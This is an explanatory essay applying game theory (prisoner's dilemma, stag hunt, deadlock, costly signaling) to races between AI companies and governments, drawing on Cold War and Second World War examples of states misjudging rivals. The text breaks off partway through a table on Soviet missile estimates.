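# Believed and actual payoffs in AI races

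## What is a race dilemma, and how can belief and fact part ways in it?

An AI race is a contest in which companies or governments sacrifice some safety to develop artificial intelligence faster, because they fear that a rival will get ahead. The best-known contestants are a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the governments of the United States and China. Many people inside these companies think the pace is dangerous, and they explain their own part in it by saying that if they stop, their rivals will not. Commentators often take this to mean that the contestants are in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which two sides each choose what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than they had to. The contestants may believe this and be wrong. They act on what they think the possible outcomes of the race are worth to them, but whether they face such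 a dilemma depends on what those outcomes are actually worth to them.

The claim had wide backing in 2026. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development at the frontier (the most capable AI models at a given time), because each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". *The Selfish Moratorium*, a blog essay on why states might want a pause, sums up the prevailing view more bluntly as "If we stop and they don't, they win everything".

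### Four payoffs and three games

The simplest model of a race has two players with two choices each. A player can race, which means speeding up and accepting less safety, or choose restraint, which means holding back for safety's sake. There are four possible outcomes, and game theorists use a standard letter for a player's payoff in each. The letters below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), and each cell gives the payoff to the player whose choices label the rows.

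| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | R, the reward | S, the sucker's payoff |
| **Player races** | T, the temptation | P, the punishment |

Someone who says "If we stop, they will not" is talking about the right-hand column, where the rival races. In that column, holding back yields S and racing yields P, and the speaker thinks P is larger. A listener does not learn what the speaker would do if the rival did stop. That choice depends on comparing T and R in the left-hand column, and this comparison distinguishes the two games that people most often confuse.

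Let 4 stand for a player's best outcome and 1 for its worst. Three orderings matter for AI races:

| Game | Ordering | T | R | P | S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | both hold back; both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | both race |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival holds back, a player gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the player gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is a dominant strategy because it gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone, and the only one here is for both to race. Each player then gets 2, but would have got 3 if both had held back.

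The stag hunt is named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. In this game, a player whose rival holds back gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing. If the rival races, racing is still better, giving 2 rather than 1. Neither choice is therefore dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both players hold back and one in which both race. In either case, a player who switches alone does worse. In some versions the hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, so that T = P, but the equilibria are the same.

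Deadlock differs from both games in that P exceeds R, meaning the players prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the players would turn down a treaty even if someone could enforce it. They therefore face no dilemma, though bystanders who bear the risk may well object.

People use the term "prisoner's dilemma" loosely. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes "the classic prisoner's dilemma" as a situation where a joint slowdown might make AI safer, but a company or state that held back alone could lose to its rivals. That gives R > P and P > S, which are also true of a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma also needs T > R, meaning that a lab would rather keep racing while its rivals hold back than hold back with them, and the description doesn't imply this.

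The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument for racing in a prisoner's dilemma requires only that each player know its own payoffs. The rival's choice makes no difference. A lab in a true prisoner's dilemma would race even if it were certain that everyone else had stopped, so "they will not stop" could not be its reason. If a lab gives that reason and we take it at its word, it is describing a stag hunt.

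In a June 2026 post quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development*, Anthropic wrote that if good verification systems existed, it would expect to slow down or pause, provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Read literally, this means Anthropic prefers R to T. But the statement is weak evidence of that preference, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers R to P and so would also sign a binding deal. Such a company would also have good reason to persuade its rivals to hold back, whatever it planned to do itself. Gizmodo found the commitment halfhearted and suspected that Anthropic had future shareholders in mind.

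The two players can also have different payoffs. Suppose one has the prisoner's dilemma numbers and the other has the stag hunt numbers. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would prefer to show restraint if the first did, but if it knows the first player's payoffs it will race too, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. Both end up worse off than under mutual restraint, which would have given them 3 and 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a game a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, because the second player's choice depends on what it knows about the first. The second player would also race if it falsely believed that the first had prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

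### What an actual payoff is

A payoff in these tables measures how much a player wants an outcome, whether the player cares about money, its own interests more broadly, or something else. In an AI race, players estimate payoffs by combining their aims with forecasts. Those forecasts can be wrong, so the payoff a player expects from an outcome can differ from the actual one.

An invented example makes this plainer. A company values winning the race safely at 10, a catastrophe at −10 and mutual restraint at 4. These numbers express its aims. Let *d* be the chance that racing alone ends in catastrophe. Then

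T = 10(1 − *d*) − 10*d* = 10 − 20*d*,

which exceeds R = 4 only if *d* is below 0.3. If the company puts *d* at 0.1, it arrives at T = 8 and concludes that it should race even against a rival that holds back. If the true chance is 0.4, T is 2, and the same company with the same aims would do better to hold back as well. Its believed payoff is 8 and its actual payoff is 2. As long as P still lies between T and S, the company thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma when its own payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

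A player's actual payoff is what an outcome would be worth to it, by its own aims, if it knew the relevant facts. For a gamble, those facts are the odds, not the result, so a company that rushed and got lucky has not shown that rushing was wise. Because nobody knows *d*, we can only compare a player's belief with what the best available evidence supports. Sometimes that evidence leaves a wide range. If it allowed any value of *d* from 0.1 to 0.4, a company that estimated *d* at 0.1 would have made no clear error, and an observer could not tell which game the company was playing.

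Data cannot refute an aim held for its own sake. A head of state who would accept a four-in-ten chance of catastrophe rather than see a rival lead, and who has the odds right, has made no factual mistake, though other people may rightly find the preference appalling. But many stated aims are means to something else. A government that wants to lead in AI because it expects the lead to make it secure can be wrong about the security, and therefore about what leading is worth to it.

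### Three situations that look alike

An observer cannot tell why two developers are racing just by seeing them race. Leaving deadlock aside, there are at least three possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The dilemma may be real, meaning that both sides have their facts right and each would keep racing even if it were sure the other had stopped. In that case, better information and promises won't help, and something has to change the payoffs. If the numbers in the table measure amounts as well as rank, a fine of 2 for racing lowers T from 4 to 2 and P from 2 to 0. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does, because it yields 3 rather than 2 if the rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races.

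Or the two sides may be in a stag hunt and race out of justified distrust. Each knows its own payoffs and the other's, and each correctly expects the other to race. Nobody is mistaken about anything. What they lack is assurance, and the amount they need follows from the payoffs. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better bet when

*q* > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

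With the stag hunt numbers above, *q* must exceed one half. If being left behind were far worse, with S at −5 instead of 1, *q* would have to exceed seven eighths. Fear of losing can therefore require more trust than the rivals have, although it does not by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Verification is the obvious remedy, but it is hard in this field. Anthropic conceded in its June post, as Gizmodo reported, that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile siloes".

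The remaining possibility is that the sides race because at least one of them has misjudged a payoff. It may have misjudged its own, like the company that wrongly believed *d* was 0.1. Or it may know its own payoffs but misread its rival's, believing the rival would exploit restraint when it would actually match it. The psychologist Scott Plous used the term "perceptual dilemma" for the case where both sides make this second mistake. Here correct information, if the players believed it, could end the race without any fine or treaty.

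Justified distrust can be hard to tell apart from misjudgement. If two sides wrongly take each other for determined racers, both will race, and each will be right about the other's actions but wrong about its motives. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, use "mistrust" for uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and "misperception", more narrowly than most writers, for imperfect observation of its actions. Inspectors can reduce misperception in this sense while leaving mistrust largely intact. Two sides can also interpret the same act differently when both see it clearly. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, most Americans thought the trip consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

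### At least two races

The players in the table could be companies or states, and the answer may differ between them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes steps at three levels. Anthropic would, on its own, give outside evaluators employee-like access. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government support because the law impedes some forms of coordination. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. A government can change a company's payoffs by fining it for racing, but no higher authority can do the same to the United States and China.

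Companies and governments stated sharply different preferences in September 2026. The four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development on the same Saturday (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Within days, President Donald Trump answered that the United States must keep its lead over China (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026). Ahead of a meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) described both men as seemingly uninterested in slowing down. Perhaps the companies are in a stag hunt and the governments in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. Public statements cannot settle that, because companies and governments risk little by talking of either restraint or winning.

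The levels also interact. An American lab that trusted every other American lab might still race because of Chinese ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to take part.

### The beliefs that decide the matter

The game the players think they are in depends mainly on four beliefs, and the game they are actually in depends mainly on whether those beliefs are true. Later sections test each belief against the evidence.

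One belief is about the size of the prize. The larger the gain from coming first, the higher T rises and, if the winner can use its lead against the loser, the lower S falls. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the usual argument for racing assumes, without saying so, that AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts this. It argues that even if American labs reached superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, Chinese labs would probably follow closely, and that the contest has no clear finish line. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), goes further and argues that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running.

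The danger of rushing, by contrast, lowers T and P, and it also lowers S if a rival's accident would harm everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, alluded to this danger in a remark quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), saying that racing at all costs seems absurd "once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". If he is right, some of those who race have misjudged their own payoffs.

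The rival's distance mostly affects S. A leader can slow down and stay ahead if its lead is measured in years, but not if it is only a few weeks. American labs and policymakers fear that their lead is that short, because Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap, as Axios noted in July.

Each side also has to guess its rival's aims. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) contrasts a greedy state, which the standard prescription is to deter, with an insecure one, for which the answer is less simple. Steps that one state takes for its own safety can make an insecure rival feel less safe and lead it to respond, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. Each side may also judge the other's aims harshly. For example, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Mike Johnson, the current House Speaker, replied that a moratorium would mean losing the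 competitive edge to China. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, saw no disagreement between the two Americans because, in their view, both wanted to contain China.

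## How can two sides that both prefer restraint end up racing?

Both players in a stag hunt like mutual restraint best, but both may still race. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A hunter who would rather eat stag than rabbit will still leave his post if he doubts that the others will stay. The others may not understand the situation, may lack the self-control to ignore a passing rabbit, or may have doubts about someone else in the party. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because a hunter who learns that a companion distrusts him will expect that companion to leave, and then he has good reason to leave first.

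A government also cannot bind its successors, so a rival that is content today may want more in ten years. States face the security dilemma too, in which the weapons one state acquires for defense can threaten others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten German colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended. Jervis wrote in his 1976 book, quoted in the NonZero Newsletter, that states seeking to defend themselves get "too much and too little". They gain the means to attack, and they lose some of the safety they wanted when others arm in response.

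People can also end up racing because they leave an outcome out of their reasoning. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes, which correspond to T, S and P in the race table. If only Britain built a line, it gained an advantage; if only Russia did, Britain was much worse off; and if both did, the advantages cancelled out. He concluded that building was, on balance, to Britain's advantage, although he admitted that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. He never considered R, the outcome in which neither built. Without R, one can't tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, or see that a treaty might be worth having.

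### How much trust restraint requires

The threshold for *q*, the chance that the rival holds back, comes from comparing two bets. Restraint has an expected payoff of *q*R + (1 − *q*)S, and racing has an expected payoff of *q*T + (1 − *q*)P. Restraint is at least as good when

*q*(R − T) ≥ (1 − *q*)(P − S).

The left side is what a player gains by restraint if the rival also holds back, weighted by the chance of that. The right side is what the player loses by restraint if the rival races, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for *q* gives the threshold stated earlier, (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

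Suppose R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Compared with racing, restraint gains a player 1 if the other also holds back and loses it 2 if the other races, so a player will hold back only if *q*, the probability that the other does, is at least two thirds. If two players are each 60 percent sure that the other will hold back, both will race, and each will get 2 instead of 4. In a prisoner's dilemma R − T is negative, so racing is better however sure a player is that the other will hold back.

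Jervis thought fear of S drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. If S rises from 0 to 1.5 in the example, the threshold falls from two thirds to one third. A state that can survive being cheated can also wait to see what its rival does before responding. Americans disagreed about the value of S when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters answered that if the Soviets had the weapon first, catastrophe would be "all but certain". The two camps valued S so differently that they could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the programme.

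By the same logic, a state can benefit from making its rival safer. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be better off if the Soviets protected their missiles against attack, since a rival that can survive betrayal has less reason to strike or arm out of fear. But such a rival is also harder to coerce, and may rely on that protection to commit aggression elsewhere.

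Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, and leaders in the same circumstances can feel more or less vulnerable. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did. Just after World War I, France was also willing to give up more for its security, so it kept a larger army and responded quickly when Germany asserted itself. Jervis suspected that this caused hostility in the 1920s that France could have avoided.

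### Why defensive steps look hostile

Governments also tend to underestimate *q*. Jervis blamed two linked failures of empathy. Leaders do not see that weapons they acquire for defence may frighten others, and when a rival arms in response, they do not see that it may be acting out of fear. A government that thinks its rival knows it is harmless will conclude that only an aggressor would object. At Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty had a guilty conscience. Senator Tom Connally agreed and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars.

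Acheson made the same assumption in the Korean War, as Jervis (1988) recounts in *War and Misperception*. While American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on China's border, Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed that it had had no cause for alarm. They therefore put the intervention down to unremitting hostility, and their view of China hardened when it might have been corrected.

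Leaders who overlook the security dilemma also underestimate the drawbacks of arming. In the 1970s Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, argued that when in doubt about Soviet intentions the United States should build up its forces, because it would need the weapons if the Soviets were aggressive and would only have wasted money if they were not. His argument left out the possibility that the buildup would frighten a peaceful Soviet Union into arming as well.

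Jervis judged that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. They sometimes read threats into conciliatory acts. They also pay most attention to dramatic events, and threats tend to be more dramatic than concessions. The Soviet withdrawal from Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression in the West. But Jervis based this judgement on a collection of episodes, and as he pointed out, scholars study conflicts more than quiet relationships, so nobody knows how often governments read each other correctly.

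These errors feed the kind of conflict Jervis described in his spiral model, in which two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could settle their differences. Each relies on threats to stay safe, and the threats confirm the other's fears. Jervis (1976) added that the process leaves leaders with rigid views of their own intentions and the other side's. He contrasted the spiral model with the deterrence model, in which an aggressor underestimates how willing others are to fight and is encouraged by concessions. A course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare explains that in both models, governments adopt dangerous policies because they wrongly expect the other side to comply. The models imply opposite remedies. Jervis thought that people who argue about which model is right mostly disagree about what a particular rival wants.

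Escalation alone does not show that the spiral model applies. The United States and Japan exchanged escalating threats throughout the 1930s, but Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred fighting to letting Japan have it. The threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. A spiral can also start without a mistake. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* treats spirals that arise from the security dilemma as a separate type, because in them a state knows that its own safety measures also threaten others.

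### When a mistake about the rival changes the choice

In a 1982 article, which he expanded in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), the political scientist Arthur Stein criticized the many writers who find a misperception before a war and assume that it caused the war. By misperception he meant being wrong about another player's current preferences. He distinguished it from miscalculation, or predicting the future wrongly, which is unavoidable when outcomes are uncertain.

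His main result is that misreading a rival does not change the choice of a player with a dominant strategy, though the outcome may surprise that player. Stein's example is again the United States and Japan, this time in 1940 and 1941, when they were in a deadlock because each preferred war to compromise. If either government expected the other to back down, war came as a shock, but a better reading of the other side would not have changed its policy. Surprise therefore does not show that a misperception affected a player's choice.

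Misperception can change a player's choice when its best move depends on what its rival does. Stein called a player a reciprocator if it holds back when it expects restraint and races when it expects racing, as both players do in a stag hunt. In the simplest form of the spiral model, a reciprocator mistakes another reciprocator for a determined racer and races, the other races in response, and both end up in a conflict that accurate knowledge would have prevented.

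Avoidable conflict can also start with an opportunist, a player that presses on if the other yields but backs down if the other stands firm. An opportunist may mistake a reciprocator for a player that will always yield, and so press on. Stein suggested that Germany may have made this mistake about Britain in July 1914, and the deterrence model describes the same error.

A mistaken belief can also help. In a stag hunt between two reciprocators, if one wrongly thinks the other will hold back unconditionally, it will hold back itself, and both get the outcome they like best. Such optimism does harm only if the rival turns out to be a determined racer, because the optimist then holds back alone and gets S.

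Stein then examined nine games that Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had used to classify historical crises. Misperception did not produce an avoidable war in any of them. This would seriously weaken the spiral model if the nine games covered every important case, but they do not include the stag hunt. They are also drawn from crises, and two frightened states may slowly build up arms without ever reaching a crisis.

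He also objected that when players move in turn, a reciprocator can respond to what its rival has just done without guessing at the rival's preferences. Misperception then matters only if the player has to predict how its rival will respond to its next move and the rival's past behaviour is a poor guide to that response. This objection is somewhat weaker when moves are hard to see, as AI training runs are.

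Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, counts errors about both intentions and capabilities among the misperceptions most relevant to war, including errors about third states. Judgements of capability and intention are often hard to separate. When American analysts predicted a "missile gap" in the late 1950s, they combined estimates of what the Soviet Union could produce with an assumption about what it would choose to produce.

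Stein assumed that players know their own payoffs, so his argument does not cover a company that underestimates the danger of rushing. If that error makes racing look like the better choice whatever the rival does, the company would race even if it knew everything about the rival.

### Did the superpowers misread each other?

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had each mistaken a rival that would reciprocate restraint for one determined to race. He used survey data from the US Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, supplemented by a review of public declarations from both countries. He concluded that the nuclear arms race was better described as a perceptual dilemma than as a prisoner's dilemma, because each side most preferred that both disarm but thought the other most preferred to arm alone.

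The table shows the structure with illustrative ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| Outcome | As Americans see it | As Soviets see it | Actual payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Only the US arms | 3, 1 | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Only the USSR arms | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Both arm | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the American column, the Soviet Union does better by arming whatever the United States does. The United States therefore expects it to arm, and arms too, because it ranks both sides arming at 2 and being the only one not to arm at 1. Soviet leaders reason the same way about the Americans. Both countries end up with 2, although each ranks mutual restraint at 4, because each is right about its own preferences but wrong about the other's.

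The evidence for those preferences is the weak point. A senator risks nothing by telling a psychologist that mutual disarmament would be best, and may want to seem peaceful. Surveys would have produced the same pattern of answers if both countries had really been in a prisoner's dilemma and people on each side had described the rival accurately but themselves too kindly. The Soviet data are weaker still, because they came from stand-ins whose answers may not have matched what Soviet leaders wanted. Public declarations don't solve the problem, since governments write them for an audience. Jervis warned that historians have to separate a statesman's true beliefs from those he wants others to think he holds, and that a state's intentions may stay unknown even when all the records are open.

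An Australian survey published in 1990 covered people with no superpower of their own to defend, including federal parliamentarians, army personnel, and members of the Chamber of Commerce and of peace groups. They described a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma, and many saw both superpowers as aggressive. This result counts somewhat against Plous, since these outsiders may have seen aggression that each superpower denied in itself. It isn't decisive, because they may instead have misjudged both superpowers in the way Plous thought each had misjudged the other.

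An experiment avoids part of this difficulty, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) placed some participants in a prisoner's dilemma and others in a perceptual dilemma. Each participant faced one of two strategies. Status Quo matched what the participant did, while Disarmament Initiatives began with unconditional cooperation and then switched to matching.

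In both games, matching kept participants competitive in their behaviour, attitudes and emotions. The opening initiatives, however, induced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. So an observer who watches two sides match each other's weapons for years learns little about which game they are in, while a unilateral concession could be informative. The experiment does not show which game the superpowers were playing, a question Plous took up again in *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993).

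### Why racing does not correct the mistake

Rivals may not learn each other's preferences even after many years, and a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd helps explain why. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes the model and tests it in a laboratory. Each player is either benign, with the preferences of a stag hunt, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Players know their own type but not their rival's. Kydd defined trust, *t*, as the probability a player assigns to its rival being benign.

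A hostile rival always races in a single round, so *q* can be no higher than *t*. With the payoffs that gave a threshold of two thirds, two benign governments will both race if each puts the other's chance of being benign at one half. Neither has reasoned badly from its estimate, and the estimate itself may be hard to fault. Jervis noted that if a statesman thinks another country is probably aggressive and it turns out not to be, that alone does not prove the estimated probability wrong.

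Higher trust may still not prevent a race, because each side must also consider what the other thinks of it. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that its rival is benign, but believes that a benign rival has only a 75 percent chance of holding back, because the rival has doubts too. Then *q* is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the government races. In Kydd's model, racing throughout is an equilibrium at every level of trust, since a benign player who expects the other to race does best by racing too. Kydd set this case aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other, since they would presumably coordinate on something better.

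Now consider what these governments learn from watching each other race. If both types race at the current level of trust, the chance that the rival is benign, given that it raced, is

*t* × 1 / (*t* × 1 + (1 − *t*) × 1) = *t*.

A government that underestimates the chance that its rival is benign can go on doing so indefinitely, because a frightened rival and a greedy one behave alike. Game theorists call this pattern a self-confirming equilibrium, a term the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. Everything the players see fits their beliefs. They are wrong about how the rival would respond to restraint, but they never find out because restraint looks too dangerous to try. Unlike in a self-fulfilling prophecy, the belief need not become true, and the rival may remain willing to match restraint.

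A government that makes the mistake Jervis described will do worse than learn nothing. Suppose it starts with *t* at one half and is convinced that its rival knows it to be harmless. It might then think that a benign rival would race only one time in five, while a hostile one would always race. When it sees the rival race, it lowers *t* to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6.

After a second such observation, *t* falls to 1/26, or about 4 percent. The government has updated its belief by the correct rule but become almost certain of something false, because it assumed that a benign rival would have little reason to race.

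### What can break the pattern

Because the players learn so little from racing, one of them has to send a costly signal, which is an action that a hostile player would be less willing to take. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that signals can reassure when trustworthy players will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. This difference is plausible because both types lose if a rival exploits their restraint, but a hostile player who shows restraint also gives up the chance to exploit the rival.

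Kydd's model has two rounds, and the first is worth α times as much as the second, so a small α makes the first round a low-stakes trial. In the version that Yoder and Haynes present, a benign player gets 2 if both sides hold back (R), 1 if it races alone (T), 0 if both race (P) and −1 if it holds back alone (S). For a hostile player, R and T are swapped. The first round reveals each player's type if benign players hold back and hostile ones race. For that to happen, each type must find its move worthwhile, given that benign players will hold back in the second round only if their rival held back in the first.

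A hostile player who races at once expects 2α*t*. If it pretends to be benign, it expects *t*(α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α, since it can then exploit a benign rival in the second round. Racing at once is at least as good when α ≥ 2*t*. A benign player expects *t*(2α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α from holding back and α*t* from racing, so for *t* below one half it holds back when α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). The stakes that separate the two types are therefore

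2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

If *t* is one third, any α from two thirds to 2 works. A suitable α exists at every positive level of trust, which is why Kydd argued that benign states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range narrows quickly as trust falls, and at *t* = 0.1 it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25. To choose a concession of the right size, a government would need to know fairly precisely how little its rival trusted it and how much the rival stood to lose.

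The laboratory results were mixed. Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates, and paired them at random for repeated games with small cash payments. They told players that the chance of meeting a benign counterpart was one third, one half or two thirds, and varied α from 0.2 to 2. As the model predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Restraint was also a better sign that a player was benign when it was riskier. Benign players made up less than 60 percent of those who held back at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest.

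But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. When the chance of meeting a benign counterpart was one third, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at stakes between 0.4 and 1. The model predicts complete success at two of those stakes. Initial distrust mattered a good deal, contrary to Kydd's claim. Students playing for a dollar may not behave as governments would. Still, these players knew the payoffs and the true odds, which governments have to guess.

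Governments have an advantage over the players because they can take more than two steps. Jervis recommended breaking a large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side loses little if the other cheats and can see how the other behaved before going further. Inspection helps for similar reasons when both sides would match restraint. It cannot guarantee what a rival will want later, but it relieves immediate worries and gives some warning. Plous's Disarmament Initiatives are similar, although they require one side to move before it has any assurance.

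Deterrence theorists reply that a greedy rival will take such steps as an invitation to take advantage. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, raise a related objection. They argue that a hostile state can imitate any concession small enough for a frightened state to risk, and will do so until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal worthwhile. In Kydd's model, when α is below 2*t*, hostile players do sometimes hold back at first in order to exploit their rivals later.

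British policy in the 1930s is the standard historical warning. Partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, British leaders were inclined to think that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with an insecure Germany, but Jervis concluded that it helped destroy Europe. Since a government may misjudge its rival in either direction, he did not infer that states should always stand firm. He wanted policies that would not fail disastrously if that judgment was wrong, with threats credible enough to stop an aggressor and reassurances credible enough to calm a frightened state. He admitted that neither decision-makers nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

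## How well did earlier rivals judge each other?

Captured papers, satellite photographs and opened archives later showed that some governments had badly misjudged their rivals during the Second World War and the Cold War. In a few cases, the record is good enough to compare what one side believed with what was true.

### The German atomic bomb

In 1942 American scientists began to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb before they did. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, shows that they had good reason. Germany had Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg, who had turned down several American job offers in the summer of 1939 to go home. Through conquest it had also gained uranium from Czechoslovakia and Belgium, cyclotrons (machines for studying nuclear reactions) in Paris and Copenhagen, and the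 only working heavy-water plant in Europe. Most of this evidence showed Germany's capabilities rather than its actual activities, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, assumed the worst. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes him as saying that he had to assume a full German effort "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary".

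Germany never started a bomb programme, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). Its nuclear energy research project cost an estimated 10 million marks, while the Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars. The German physicists never worked out how a bomb would function, although two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had sketched the essentials within days in 1940. The historian Mark Walker thinks the Germans worked as hard as they could with the materials they had, but he agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

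There were signs of this during the war. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read the journals for the first few years of the war and found them reassuring. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, noticed that one German paper seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point, but he warned that the ignorance might be faked. This was hard to rule out, because a country hiding a bomb programme would also want to look idle.

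The Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies across Europe in search of German scientists and their papers, settled the question of how far Germany's atomic bomb project had got. In Strasbourg in late 1944 it found letters and memos showing that the Germans had not yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had done almost two years earlier. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific chief, judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

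Goudsmit expected to be home around Christmas. Instead, Washington enlarged Alsos and assigned it to keep German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands. The Manhattan Project also continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December because the German threat had been his only reason for being there. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that some colleagues who shared his concerns stayed out of scientific curiosity, others because the bomb might save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used. He also remembers Groves remarking in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this about forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. If he remembered the meaning correctly, Groves already had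 another reason to continue before the German threat disappeared.

The Germans misjudged their rivals as well. In August 1945, British agents secretly recorded ten German scientists held at a country house. Bernstein and Cassidy report in *Bomb Apologetics* that the group had believed itself far ahead of the Allies. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg first suggested that some dilettante had bluffed the Americans.

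### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show that the intelligence agencies shared this worry but disagreed widely about the numbers. The table compares their 1960 forecasts with their September 1961 figures, made after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union.

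| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
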